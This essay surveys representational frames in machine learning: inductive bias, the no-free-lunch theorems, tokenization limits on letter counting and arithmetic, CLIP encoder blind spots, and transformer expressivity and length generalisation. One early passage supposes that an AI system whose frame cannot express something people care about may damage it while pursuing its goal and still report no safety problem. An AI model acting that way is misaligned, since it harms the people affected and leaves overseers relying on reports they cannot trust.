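# Can an AI System Evaluate Its Own Representational Frame, and What Decides Which Patterns It Can Recognise?

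## What a representational frame is, and why every learner has one

A machine-learning system adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, then responds to new cases. Before training can start, somebody has to decide how to represent the world as numbers, what the system will be able to compute from those numbers, and what will count as doing well. These decisions make up the system's representational frame.

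A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, illustrates each part of the frame. Its *input encoding* cuts text into tokens, mostly words and fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. Its *architecture* is usually a transformer, a stack of layers that combine information from all the tokens so far. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the network gives every token on the list a score after the last layer. Its *training objective* rewards a high probability for the token that actually came next. Training then sets the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the layers. The model may learn to predict "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but this training will not change its list of tokens or the layout of its layers.

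This definition excludes training data from the frame, although the line is not sharp, since somebody chose the data too. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) counts the data among the sources of a language model's leanings, along with tokenization, the training objective and two features of the architecture. These features are attention, which weighs how much each earlier token matters to the current one, and the method of marking token order.

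The subject matters in practice for AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on what people want. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, take value alignment to mean that a system respects relevant human goals, values and constraints and does not merely maximise a specified reward. But a system's goals and its reports about itself can use only the terms its frame provides. If those terms cannot express something people care about, the system may damage it while pursuing its goal and still report no safety problem.

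### Inductive bias

A learner cannot generalise from data without making assumptions. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell explained why in a short 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Many rules fit any given set of examples, and they disagree about new cases. A learner that relies only on the examples has no basis for choosing one rule over another, so it can only repeat what it has already seen. Mitchell called this missing basis "bias", which he defined, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The term is not a criticism here. It is now usually called *inductive bias*, because induction means inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones.

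Such a bias can be a hard restriction or a soft preference. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use the example of a learner that predicts whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. Suppose the mangoes are plotted on a chart with those two axes. A learner that can only separate good mangoes from bad ones with a single straight line has a *restriction* bias, because it cannot express "good when neither too hard nor too soft". A learner that can draw any curve, but picks the smoothest one that fits, has a *preference* bias. For a neural network, Sterkenburg and colleagues identify the restriction with the architecture, which fixes the set of functions the network can produce as its weights vary.

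The difference matters for self-evaluation because enough data can overturn a preference, but no amount of data can overturn a restriction. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) explains this using probability. In its model, a learner rules out the hypotheses that an observation contradicts and shares their probability among the rest. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, so the learner can never find out that it was wrong to exclude it. *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (Utgoff and Mitchell, 1982) had already described the same problem in practice. If the description language is unsuitable, a concept may be impossible to state and therefore impossible to learn.

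According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, the biases of large networks look more like soft preferences than a hard limit on hypotheses. This flexibility applies to what a network does with its input, not to how that input is encoded. As Muhlstein notes, the learner's alphabet of possible observations defines which distinctions it can perceive at all. The mango learner has no access to smell, so a more flexible curve will not help it distinguish mangoes that differ only in smell.

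Even soft biases have measurable effects. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small language models and varied only their activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its internal numbers. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them, and used them to train fresh models on the same dataset or another. Only 128 numbers passed from the first stage to the second. For each of the seven datasets, curves tuned to that dataset improved learning on it, but curves tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and on code. Curves tuned on scrambled text, which keeps token frequencies but destroys token order, gave very poor results, so the gains do not come from token frequencies alone.

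The models were small, with at most 120 million weights, and the size of the effect in large models is unknown. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) found only small differences between the standard transformer and existing alternative designs on a set of children's stories, and took this as a sign that transformers suit language well. Both findings can be true, because a design that suits most text may still make some patterns harder to learn than necessary.

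### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert published a mathematical counterpart to Mitchell's point in the 1990s. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that if we give every possible problem equal weight, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases outside the training data.

This example, adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), is small enough to check by hand. An unknown rule answers yes or no to every string of three bits. There are eight such strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees that the answer is "no" for six of the strings (000, 001, 010, 011, 100 and 101), but it has not seen the answers for 110 or 111. Exactly four of the 256 rules agree with what it has seen.

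| Rule that fits all six answers | 110 | 111 | Score of the guess "no, no" | Score of the guess "no, yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never yes | no | no | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Yes when all three bits are 1 | no | yes | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Yes when the first two bits are 1 and the third is 0 | yes | no | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Yes when the first two bits are 1 | yes | yes | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Average | | | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

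After six answers of "no", every guess about the two remaining inputs, 110 and 111, is right half the time on average across the four rules that are still possible. This is because two of the four rules give "yes" on 110 and two give "no", and the same holds for 111. Guessing "no" twice may seem sensible, and it is right on both inputs if the rule is "never yes", but it is wrong on both if the rule is "yes when the first two bits are 1", which is also a simple rule. A cleverer use of the six answers would not help, because they are identical under all four rules.

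The same holds for larger numbers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible answers and *m* inputs already seen, *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those rules give each possible answer, a share of 1/*k* whatever the data were.

A learner can use earlier problems to refine its bias, but it cannot get its first bias that way. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that learning which bias to have is one more learning problem, so the same count applies, with whole problems in place of single inputs. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from inputs to answers. Every day brings one input, and the creatures that answer wrongly die. After three days, all the survivors have been right about three inputs, but if the first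 generation contained every function in equal numbers, they do no better than chance on the fourth. Animals presumably acquired their biases through evolution, which works only because the starting population already favoured some functions over others.

Only someone who weights all possible rules equally can conclude from the theorem that all learning methods are equally good in the actual world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this weighting already assumes that seen cases carry no information about unseen ones. With equal weights, the theorem compares learning methods in a universe where learning is impossible. Wolpert himself warns against reading the theorem as an endorsement of equal weights. He concludes from it that a learner does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it meets. He also notes, fairly, that just saying the real world is not uniform does not tell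 anyone which learner to use.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker claim that doesn't assume equal weights. For any learner that relies on data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This is enough to show that every learner has a frame that affects how well it does.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives empirical grounds for optimism about how much trouble this causes in practice. Real datasets compress well, unlike almost all randomly drawn datasets, which have no description much shorter than the data. Neural networks are biased towards patterns with short descriptions, and Goldblum and colleagues found this bias even in untrained language models with random weights. They also found that networks built for images could learn from tables of airline delays, which have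 no spatial structure. One broad bias may therefore work for a wide range of real problems.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn are not satisfied with this kind of explanation. Classical theory proves a link between a simple *class* of models and reliable generalisation, but no such theorem covers the simplicity of an individual model, so the appeal to simplicity relies on a substantive assumption. Muhlstein's argument adds a further difficulty, since changing the description language can reverse which of two hypotheses is shorter. The record of neural networks is a good reason to trust their bias on problems like those they have already handled, but a much weaker reason to trust it on new kinds of problem. For those, it becomes pressing to know whether a system could tell for itself if its bias suits the problem.

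### What "evaluate" can mean

Suppose the rule in the three-bit case really depends on a fourth bit, which the input encoding drops. The correct answer for the string 110 is now sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so the learner never stops making errors on it. A learner that records its errors can *detect* that something is wrong.

*Locating* the fault is much harder. A missing fourth bit would explain persistent errors on 110, but a rule with an element of chance or a careless teacher would explain them equally well. The three bits and the answers may not be enough to tell these causes apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the same distinction: a model can report what it has failed at, but has no access to what it has been missing.

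Now somebody offers a second learner that receives all four bits. We can judge the old frame against this alternative without understanding what the fourth bit stands for, by running both learners on the same fresh cases and counting the errors. Gordon and desJardins similarly treat the choice between biases as a search that a program could carry out. Such a search needs candidates and a standard for comparing them, and the usual standard, cross-validation, has assumptions of its own. It holds back part of the data and selects whichever learner predicts that part best. Wolpert considers a perverse scientist who selects the learner that predicts it worst. Over all possible problems, this scientist wins as often as one who uses cross-validation normally. No proof supports cross-validation, then, but it has a good record. Goldblum and colleagues find that using it to choose among many learners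 works well on real data.

A system might therefore succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, it can detect a failure that it can't locate, or pick the better of two frames without identifying what was wrong with the worse one.

### Where the system ends

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. For example, a language model may have to multiply two twelve-digit numbers. The narrowest system is *one pass through the network*, which takes in text and produces scores for the next token after a fixed number of layers. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) writes this pass as a function *g*. Applying *g* repeatedly, with each new token added to the input, gives a function *f* that leads from the question to a whole answer. The system described by *f* is *the model with its written reasoning*, or chain of thought. It can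 write down partial products and read them back, which a single pass cannot do.

A wider boundary includes *the model with tools*, such as a calculator, a search engine or a program that the model writes and runs. A tool may encode information differently from the network, so its output may reveal a difference that the network's input encoding hides. The widest boundary includes *the whole development process*, with the engineers, their tests and the next round of training. At this level the frame itself can change. If the model is bad at arithmetic, the engineers may change how numbers are split into tokens, the architecture or what training rewards.

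The two ends of this range differ in what they leave open to revision. Pu and colleagues give the example of a program that writes software. An instruction to run tests before handing in the work changes how the program does its task, whereas a rule for choosing which past attempts go into the next round of training changes how it learns, and so is part of its inductive bias. In conventional machine learning, a human designer sets this bias. Some methods automate part of that work under a fixed outer procedure, and in what Pu and colleagues call recursive self-improvement, the system also revises the outer procedure. Ebtekar and colleagues' argument about learned biases applies at each of these levels. A system that can revise more of its own learning process can examine assumptions that were previously fixed, but it must still start with some assumptions.

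### How far a frame resembles a set of axioms

Starting assumptions that a system did not derive, and on which all its conclusions depend, closely resemble axioms, the statements that a mathematical theory accepts without proof. For some learners the likeness is exact. Riddle's (1999) teaching notes formally define an inductive bias as a minimal set of assertions which, added to the training examples, makes the learner's classifications follow by deduction. Her example is an algorithm that works from a given set of candidate rules, and its bias is the single assertion that the true rule is in the set. If the set contains only "never yes" and "yes when all three bits are 1", both candidates fit the six answers in the table, and both give "no" for 110. Given the assertion, "no" for 110 is therefore a theorem, while 111 stays open because the two candidates give different answers for it. A different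 set of candidates would have led to different theorems.

The comparison breaks down for a trained network because its weights are numbers, which are neither true nor false. An analyst can describe a network's bias from outside as a list of assertions, but nobody knows how to write a complete list for a large language model, and much of its content would be a matter of degree. The curves that Teney and colleagues tuned changed what their models learned well, but it is hard to see what assertion the shape of a curve would express.

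A language model's outputs also differ from theorems. A theory is closed under proof, meaning that it includes everything that follows from its axioms. A language model may give two facts correctly and still get wrong the conclusion that follows from them. Teney and colleagues list such multi-hop reasoning, which combines several facts, among the things that state-of-the-art models still struggle with. Better models will make fewer of these mistakes, but nothing in next-token training guarantees that they make none. In classical logic, a single contradiction also makes every statement provable, whereas a model that contradicts itself on one subject can still answer sensibly about others. For these reasons, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what certain consistent formal systems can prove, do not apply to a neural network merely because it too has starting points it did not choose.

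## Input encoding: which differences reach the system

The learner in the three-bit example kept failing on 110 because its input encoding had dropped a fourth bit. A different encoding might replace each string with an arbitrary letter, so that 110 becomes "D" and 111 becomes "G". This loses no information, because anyone with the list of letters can turn them back into bits. But the rule "yes when the first two bits are 1" becomes "yes for D and G", and the learner has to discover from examples that D and G belong together, because the letters don't show which bits the strings share.

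An encoding can lose information, or it can keep the information but hide its structure. Let *e* be the encoding and *f* everything the system computes afterwards. A lossy encoding *conflates* at least two inputs *x* and *y*, meaning *e*(*x*) = *e*(*y*). Then *f*(*e*(*x*)) = *f*(*e*(*y*)) whatever *f* is, so the system responds to both inputs the same way, even when it reports on itself. If the difference matters to a task, the system has a *blind spot*. A lossless encoding gives different inputs different codes, so some function can recover the original input, but a network may not be able to learn that function.

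Information theory extends this to partial losses through the data-processing inequality, which *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) uses in a proof about language models. If a network computes an output *Y* from an internal state *H* alone, then *Y* cannot carry more information about any quantity *V* than *H* does (*I*(*V*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*V*;*H*)). A later layer can still guess a missing detail. It may guess that a blurred clock in an advertisement shows ten past ten, because most clocks in advertisements do, but it will make the same guess when the clock shows another time.

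### How a word becomes token numbers

Most language models get their list of tokens from a procedure called byte pair encoding. As Singh and Strouse (2024) describe in *Tokenization counts*, the procedure starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the list as a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The split varies between models. For example, "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four to nine tokens, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026).

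Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", which are numbers 4051 and 977 on its list. The network receives only those two numbers. The spelling is still recoverable in principle, because each number stands for a fixed string and joining the strings restores the word. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Arcee, describes a fallback to single bytes that can encode any text, however unusual.

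But the network does not receive the list of strings. The number 977 does not indicate that "berry" contains two r's, so the network has to learn this as a fact about token 977, and learn similar facts about every other token. The four models in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) have vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The network can learn some of these spelling facts from text that spells words out. It can learn others from related strings that the tokenizer splits differently, an explanation that Uzan and Pinter (2025) cite from earlier research in *CharBench*.

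### Counting letters

The question "How many r's are in strawberry?" became famous because good language models got it wrong. Uzan and Pinter asked seven models similar questions about strings of four to ten characters. The models counted a given letter correctly 77% of the time on average, and the best, GPT-4o, reached 89%. They were much worse at finding a letter's position, correctly locating its first occurrence 44% of the time and its last 32%.

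The evidence that tokenization explains all of these failures is mixed. In the counting task, the number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct (average correlation −0.05). The length of the word and the true count mattered more. For letter positions, accuracy fell as the token containing the letter got longer, as one would expect if long tokens hide the order of their letters.

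*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between English words and random strings of the same length, on five tasks such as giving the length of a string. Tokenizers cut the random strings into smaller pieces, with 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a significant difference, and in 23 of those the random input was easier. Familiarity can't explain this, since the English words presumably appeared far more often in the models' training data. Still, most comparisons showed no significant difference, so tokenization is one cause of error among several.

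Another cause seems to be how a network uses the information it has recovered. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion weights, allowing one pass through the network per answer. The correct counts were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so guessing would score about 33%, and the models did little better. Yet a simple classifier trained on the internal numbers of the early and middle layers could identify the count. Some of the last layers then lowered the score of the correct answer.

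Such classifiers need careful controls. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) notes that only a fairly long word can contain the same letter three times, so a classifier that seems to detect the count may be detecting word length. In one of the paper's own samples, the number of repeated letters in a word already predicted much of the answer. The paper also reports that networks store information about letters along with the word, and that a later signal, which depends on the question, grows with model size.

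Current models can do much better when they write the letters out. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) compared six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on five counting questions, with their reasoning mode on and off. Both Claude models were right every time even with reasoning off, and they spelled the word out in 100% and 87% of those replies. The models that rarely spelled the word out with reasoning off gained the most from turning it on. Spelling works because each written letter becomes its own token, which the model then reads back. In effect, the model re-encodes the word in a form that suits the task, which is possible only because the original tokens kept the information.

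This remedy has limits. *SubTokenTest* (2026) found that reasoning reduced such failures in large models but required an extreme number of extra tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) collected screenshots from November 2025 in which leading chatbots answered the strawberry question correctly but failed on variations, such as "strawberry" with an extra r. It also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The screenshots are too few to establish how common these failures are, but they show that one correct answer is poor evidence of a general ability to spell.

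### Splitting numbers

Arithmetic gives a clearer test, because experimenters can change how a number is split without changing its value. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse found that adding commas made the groups start from the right, as in the following sum.

| | Groups from the left | Groups from the right |
|---|---|---|
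| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |
| GPT-3.5, accuracy over all problems | 75.6% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4, accuracy over all problems | 84.4% | 98.9% |

When digits are grouped from the right, each token of the answer depends on the two tokens in the same column and perhaps a carry. When they are grouped from the left, the tokens no longer line up if the answer has more digits than the numbers being added. To produce "315" in the table, the model needs digits from two different tokens of each number. GPT-3.5 got 8.25% of such problems right. It always got the first three digits correct, and in nearly all its wrong answers the fourth digit, where the second token begins, was wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference.

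Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well as commas, which suggests that the improvement did not come from commas being common in ordinary text. Extra tokens that did not line up the columns did not help. When the models repeated the problem with commas before answering, they did nearly as well as when they were given the commas. They could therefore convert one grouping into the other in writing, but they did not do so within a single pass.

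These models were from 2023, and developers have since tokenized numbers in different ways. According to *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), the Gemma and Mistral families give each digit its own token, whereas Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 have tokens for multi-digit numbers. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* cites Singh and Strouse to justify grouping digits from the right.

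The way numbers are split into tokens changes what a network has to learn. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that a model with three-digit tokens has to compute a whole group of digits in one pass, while one with single-digit tokens can leave later digits to later passes. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) trained small models from scratch under several schemes. Single digits did better than ordinary fragments but used more tokens. A specially designed code with one token per number was nearly perfect at comparing numbers and at one-step calculations, but the single-token codes did worse than the ordinary schemes at computing an average.

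An experiment in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that a lossless encoding can hide structure from a network. It trained networks to add six-digit numbers under two tokenizers, both of which identify every number exactly. One split each number into two groups of three digits, and the networks developed internal representations of useful properties, such as whether a number is even and what its last digit is. The other gave most numbers their own token, and none of these representations appeared. With whole-number tokens, what a network learns about 482,917 does not automatically carry over to 482,918.

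Some number encodings lose information. xVal represents a number by a single token with a continuous value, and *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) notes that this discards the exact digits in return for smoothness. Sorting a coordinate into bins also loses information, since all positions in a bin share one token.

### How two pictures get nearly the same vector

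A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, usually consists of an image encoder followed by a language model. The image encoder is a trained network, but it serves as the language model's input encoding. Many systems have used CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI released in 2021.

One version of CLIP shrinks the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into 576 square patches. Its layers then produce a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch and another that summarises the whole picture. Training moves this summary vector towards the vector of the picture's caption and away from the vectors of other captions.

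This process can lose information at two points. Shrinking loses information because many different 12-megapixel photographs shrink to the same small version, which has about a hundredth as many pixels. Training can cause a further loss. The caption "a dog on grass" fits a dog facing left and a dog facing right equally well, so training puts little pressure on the system to record the direction in the summary vector. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) notes that different pictures may even receive identical vectors.

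*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched systematically for such cases. It compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors for two pictures point in the same direction. It kept pairs of pictures whose similarity was above 0.95 for CLIP but below 0.6 for DINOv2. The researchers examined these "CLIP-blind pairs" by eye and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as which way a dog is facing. A model scored on a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so random guessing would score 25%.

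Human participants answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Among the models, tested between September and December 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than guessing on the pairs. Open models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP. The researchers chose the pairs because CLIP handled them badly, so these scores do not show how often the problem arises with ordinary pictures.

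### Lost from the summary, but not from the encoder

Two vectors with a similarity of 0.95 still differ slightly, and the summary vector is not the encoder's only output. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, therefore asked whether the encoder had actually lost the missing details. They compared CLIP with vision-language models that used CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen, so any improvement had to come from what happened after encoding.

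When two pictures differed only in whether one object was to the left or right of another, CLIP chose the correct caption for 49.0% of individual pictures, but for both pictures in only 1.9% of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. CLIP did worse because it nearly always chose the same caption for both pictures, so one answer was right and the other wrong. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses the same frozen encoder, got 93.2% of the pairs right, so the encoder had recorded the difference between left and right.

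Li and colleagues traced the difference to several design choices, including the use of patch vectors, information about each patch's position, and the use of the question to give relevant patches more weight. CLIP compares captions only with the summary vector, whereas LLaVA-1.5 receives all 576 patch vectors. A version of LLaVA-1.5 that they trained on the summary vector alone scored 8.7% on the left-right pairs, compared with 68.9% for a comparable version with the patch vectors. Patch vectors alone were not enough, since a version of CLIP trained to use them still got only about 10% of such pairs right. On the CLIP-blind pairs, rewritten as a caption-matching task, CLIP scored 14.0% and three models with its frozen encoder scored between 30.7% and 50.0%. Much of the encoder's apparent blind spot therefore came from how CLIP uses the encoder's output. The remaining errors could come from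 lost detail or from a language model that makes poor use of the detail it gets.

The evidence for the newest models comes from other tests. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), accuracy in three categories of task rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5: from 42% to 56%, 71% to 85%, and 65% to 84%. These tasks do not isolate the image encoder, so the improvement could have come from any part of the system. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models still give the same answer about a visual illusion after the picture is edited to change the correct answer. It lists both low resolution and a language model's tendency to give the familiar answer among the possible causes.

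### What scale can repair

If the input encoding hides structure without removing it, a larger model trained on more data may be able to recover it, and the results mostly show improvement. Larni and colleagues asked three sizes of Qwen3.5 to report a string's length. Accuracy rose from 70% with 2 billion weights to 88% with 9 billion and 96% with 27 billion. The effect of digit grouping also shrank between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. But when Larni and colleagues asked for the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model was exactly right only 6.75% of the time. This task requires keeping count over thousands of characters, so tokenization is probably not the only obstacle.

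Scaling the encoder has had less consistent effects. *Eyes Wide Shut?* tested ten CLIP-type encoders on a related set of 135 pairs. The largest, with 5 billion weights, scored 33.3%, while the best had fewer than 1 billion and scored 39.3%. Another encoder with the same basic design and size as the best scored only 25.2%, so the training data and method mattered at least as much as size. Larger encoders did clearly better on only two of nine kinds of detail. This breakdown is rough because each kind has only 15 pairs, so a single pair changes the score by 6.67 points, as *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns.

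Training or adding layers after the loss cannot recover strictly lost information, so the repair has to come earlier. Developers can retrain the encoder or add a second one. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* lists several retraining methods with higher reported scores on CLIP-blind pairs. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, an early version of LLaVA scored 5.5% on the pairs with CLIP alone and 16.7% with vectors from both CLIP and DINOv2. Raising the resolution from 224 to 336 pixels with CLIP alone increased the score only to 6.0%, so shrinking the pictures was not the main problem.

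It is often hard to tell in advance which kind of repair a system needs. The usual test is to train a new network to recover the missing detail from the encoded input. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) does this at the connection between image encoder and language model, trying to reconstruct the original patch vectors and measuring the error for each patch. Recovering the detail proves that the encoded input still contained it, as with left and right in LLaVA-1.5, but failure is weaker evidence because a better network might have succeeded. In either case, the test needs the original input, which a system that receives only the encoded version does not have.

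## Architecture: which rules a network can compute and extend

In the task computer scientists call PARITY, a network reads a string of a's and b's, one token per letter, and has to answer whether the number of a's is even. The input encoding preserves all the information the network needs, yet transformers usually make errors on strings longer than those they trained on.

This failure raises three separate questions. Can any setting of the weights make the network follow the rule on strings of every length? Does training find such a setting? Does a network that is right on its training strings stay right on longer ones (*length generalisation*)? For PARITY, a network can do well on short strings without having a rule that works on long ones.

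### A fixed number of layers

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Some designs limit how far back attention reaches, and researchers have varied this limit in experiments on planetary orbits. A small network then processes the result at each position. The number of layers is the same for a string of ten letters as for a string of a million.

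Averaging is better suited to checking whether most letters in a string are a's than to computing PARITY. If a position gives equal weight to 1,000 letters, of which 500 are a's, the average can record their share as 0.500. Changing one b into an a raises the share to 0.501. A one-letter change rarely affects which letter is in the majority, but it always changes the answer to PARITY. As strings grow, the gap between one share and the next shrinks, while the network's numbers have limited precision.

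Complexity theory describes this kind of parallel computation with circuits. The class *TC0* contains the problems that circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. These circuits can use threshold gates, which output "yes" if at least a set number of their inputs are "yes".

PARITY lies in TC0. For strings of four letters, one layer of gates tests for "at least one a", "at least two a's" and so on up to four. The next layers check whether the count is zero, two or four. The count is two, for example, if "at least two" is true and "at least three" is false. Longer strings need more gates, but the number of layers stays the same.

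*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier proofs place transformers inside TC0, even if the precision of their numbers grows polynomially with the input length. No setting of the weights can therefore solve a problem outside TC0 in a single pass at every length. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives two probable examples of such problems: deciding whether a nested logical formula is true, and tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. These are only probable because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer, although most researchers assume that it is.

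All of this applies to inputs of unlimited length. At any fixed length, a large enough transformer can approximate any function from input sequences to output sequences, according to earlier work cited in *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025).

### Rules that a counting program can express

TC0 allows a different circuit for each input length, whereas a trained transformer applies the same weights to every length. C-RASP, a small programming language, models this more closely. A C-RASP program moves along a string and, at each position, can check the current symbol and count how many positions so far meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not".

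For example, a program can check whether brackets match and are never nested more than four deep. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, do this with *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing one. In words, the program is:

1. So far, there are at least as many a's as b's.
2. So far, there are at most four more a's than b's.
3. Lines 1 and 2 have been true at every position so far.
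4. So far, there are equally many a's and b's.

The string passes if lines 3 and 4 are true at its last letter. The same four lines work for strings of any length. According to Zetzsche and colleagues, C-RASP covers a strictly smaller set of problems than TC0 and matches what transformers can express under certain assumptions about limited precision. A transformer confined to C-RASP can follow only rules that a fixed list of counts and comparisons can decide.

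PARITY is not one of these rules. On a string of only a's that keeps getting longer, a test such as "at least five a's so far" changes its result once and then stays the same. If a program counts the positions that pass such a test, the count eventually either stops or rises by one with every letter. Sums and differences of such counts eventually rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so any comparison between them also settles on one result. A program has finitely many lines, so beyond some length all its tests have settled, but the correct answer to PARITY still changes with every new letter.

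An extended version of the language, C-RASP[Pos], can also test whether a position is odd or even. This solves PARITY for strings of only a's, where the position equals the count of a's, but not for strings that also contain b's, where the two can differ. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Xinting Huang and colleagues that C-RASP[Pos] cannot express PARITY either.

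### From programs to longer inputs

C-RASP matters for trained networks because it is linked to length generalisation, though researchers have proved the link in only one direction. Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP[Pos] program exists for a task, an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs once its training inputs are long enough. As Kraus and colleagues describe it, this learner perfectly fits all the training data up to some length and prefers simple solutions within a restricted class of transformers. The proof covers transformers that mark each position with its own vector (absolute position encoding) or do not mark positions at all. Ordinary training adjusts the weights step by step on a sample of the data, so it doesn't come with this guarantee.

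The evidence that transformers fail to generalise when no program exists is mostly experimental. Veitsman and colleagues offer an explanation for this failure. A transformer can copy a text of up to 100 tokens by pairing each output position with a fixed input position, but doing this for longer texts requires a larger network or larger weights. If training favours simple solutions, it will tend to find one that works only for the trained lengths.

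The broadest test so far is by Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), who studied regular languages in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. PARITY is an example, since a machine needs only two states for it, "even so far" and "odd so far". They worked out exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program and found an efficient procedure for checking whether a given language has one. They then trained small transformers on 125 regular languages, with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers had to report the machine's state after each symbol.

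Networks stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths if the language had a C-RASP program. If it did not, accuracy usually collapsed soon after 50 symbols, even though the networks had scored 100% on fresh strings of the trained lengths. The researchers tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language to find networks with that score. Their main results show only the best network for each language, so they are good evidence of what training can find, but not of what it usually finds.

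The same limits affect more practical tasks, such as checking whether a plan works, which Sarrof and colleagues studied in transformers. In one of their examples, each action in a plan either adds balls of some colour to a bag or removes all the balls of that colour. Suppose the rules forbid adding a colour that is already there or removing one that is absent. If the bag starts empty, it contains red balls exactly when "add red" has occurred more often than "remove red", and a C-RASP program can check this. Without those restrictions, the plan "add red, add red, remove red" leaves no red balls despite having more additions than removals. The network then has to find the last action that affected red balls, which no C-RASP[Pos] program can do in general. Experiments on several planning problems agreed with the theory.

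### How much training is enough

Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a sufficient training length exists but doesn't give its value. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program to be learned, even if the learner sees every string up to that length.

The proof uses two programs that agree on all short strings and first disagree on a longer one. Training has to include strings long enough to show the disagreement, or the learner can't tell which program is correct. If an algorithm could calculate a sufficient length, it could decide whether any two programs are equivalent by comparing them on every string up to that length. This would also decide whether a given program accepts any string at all.

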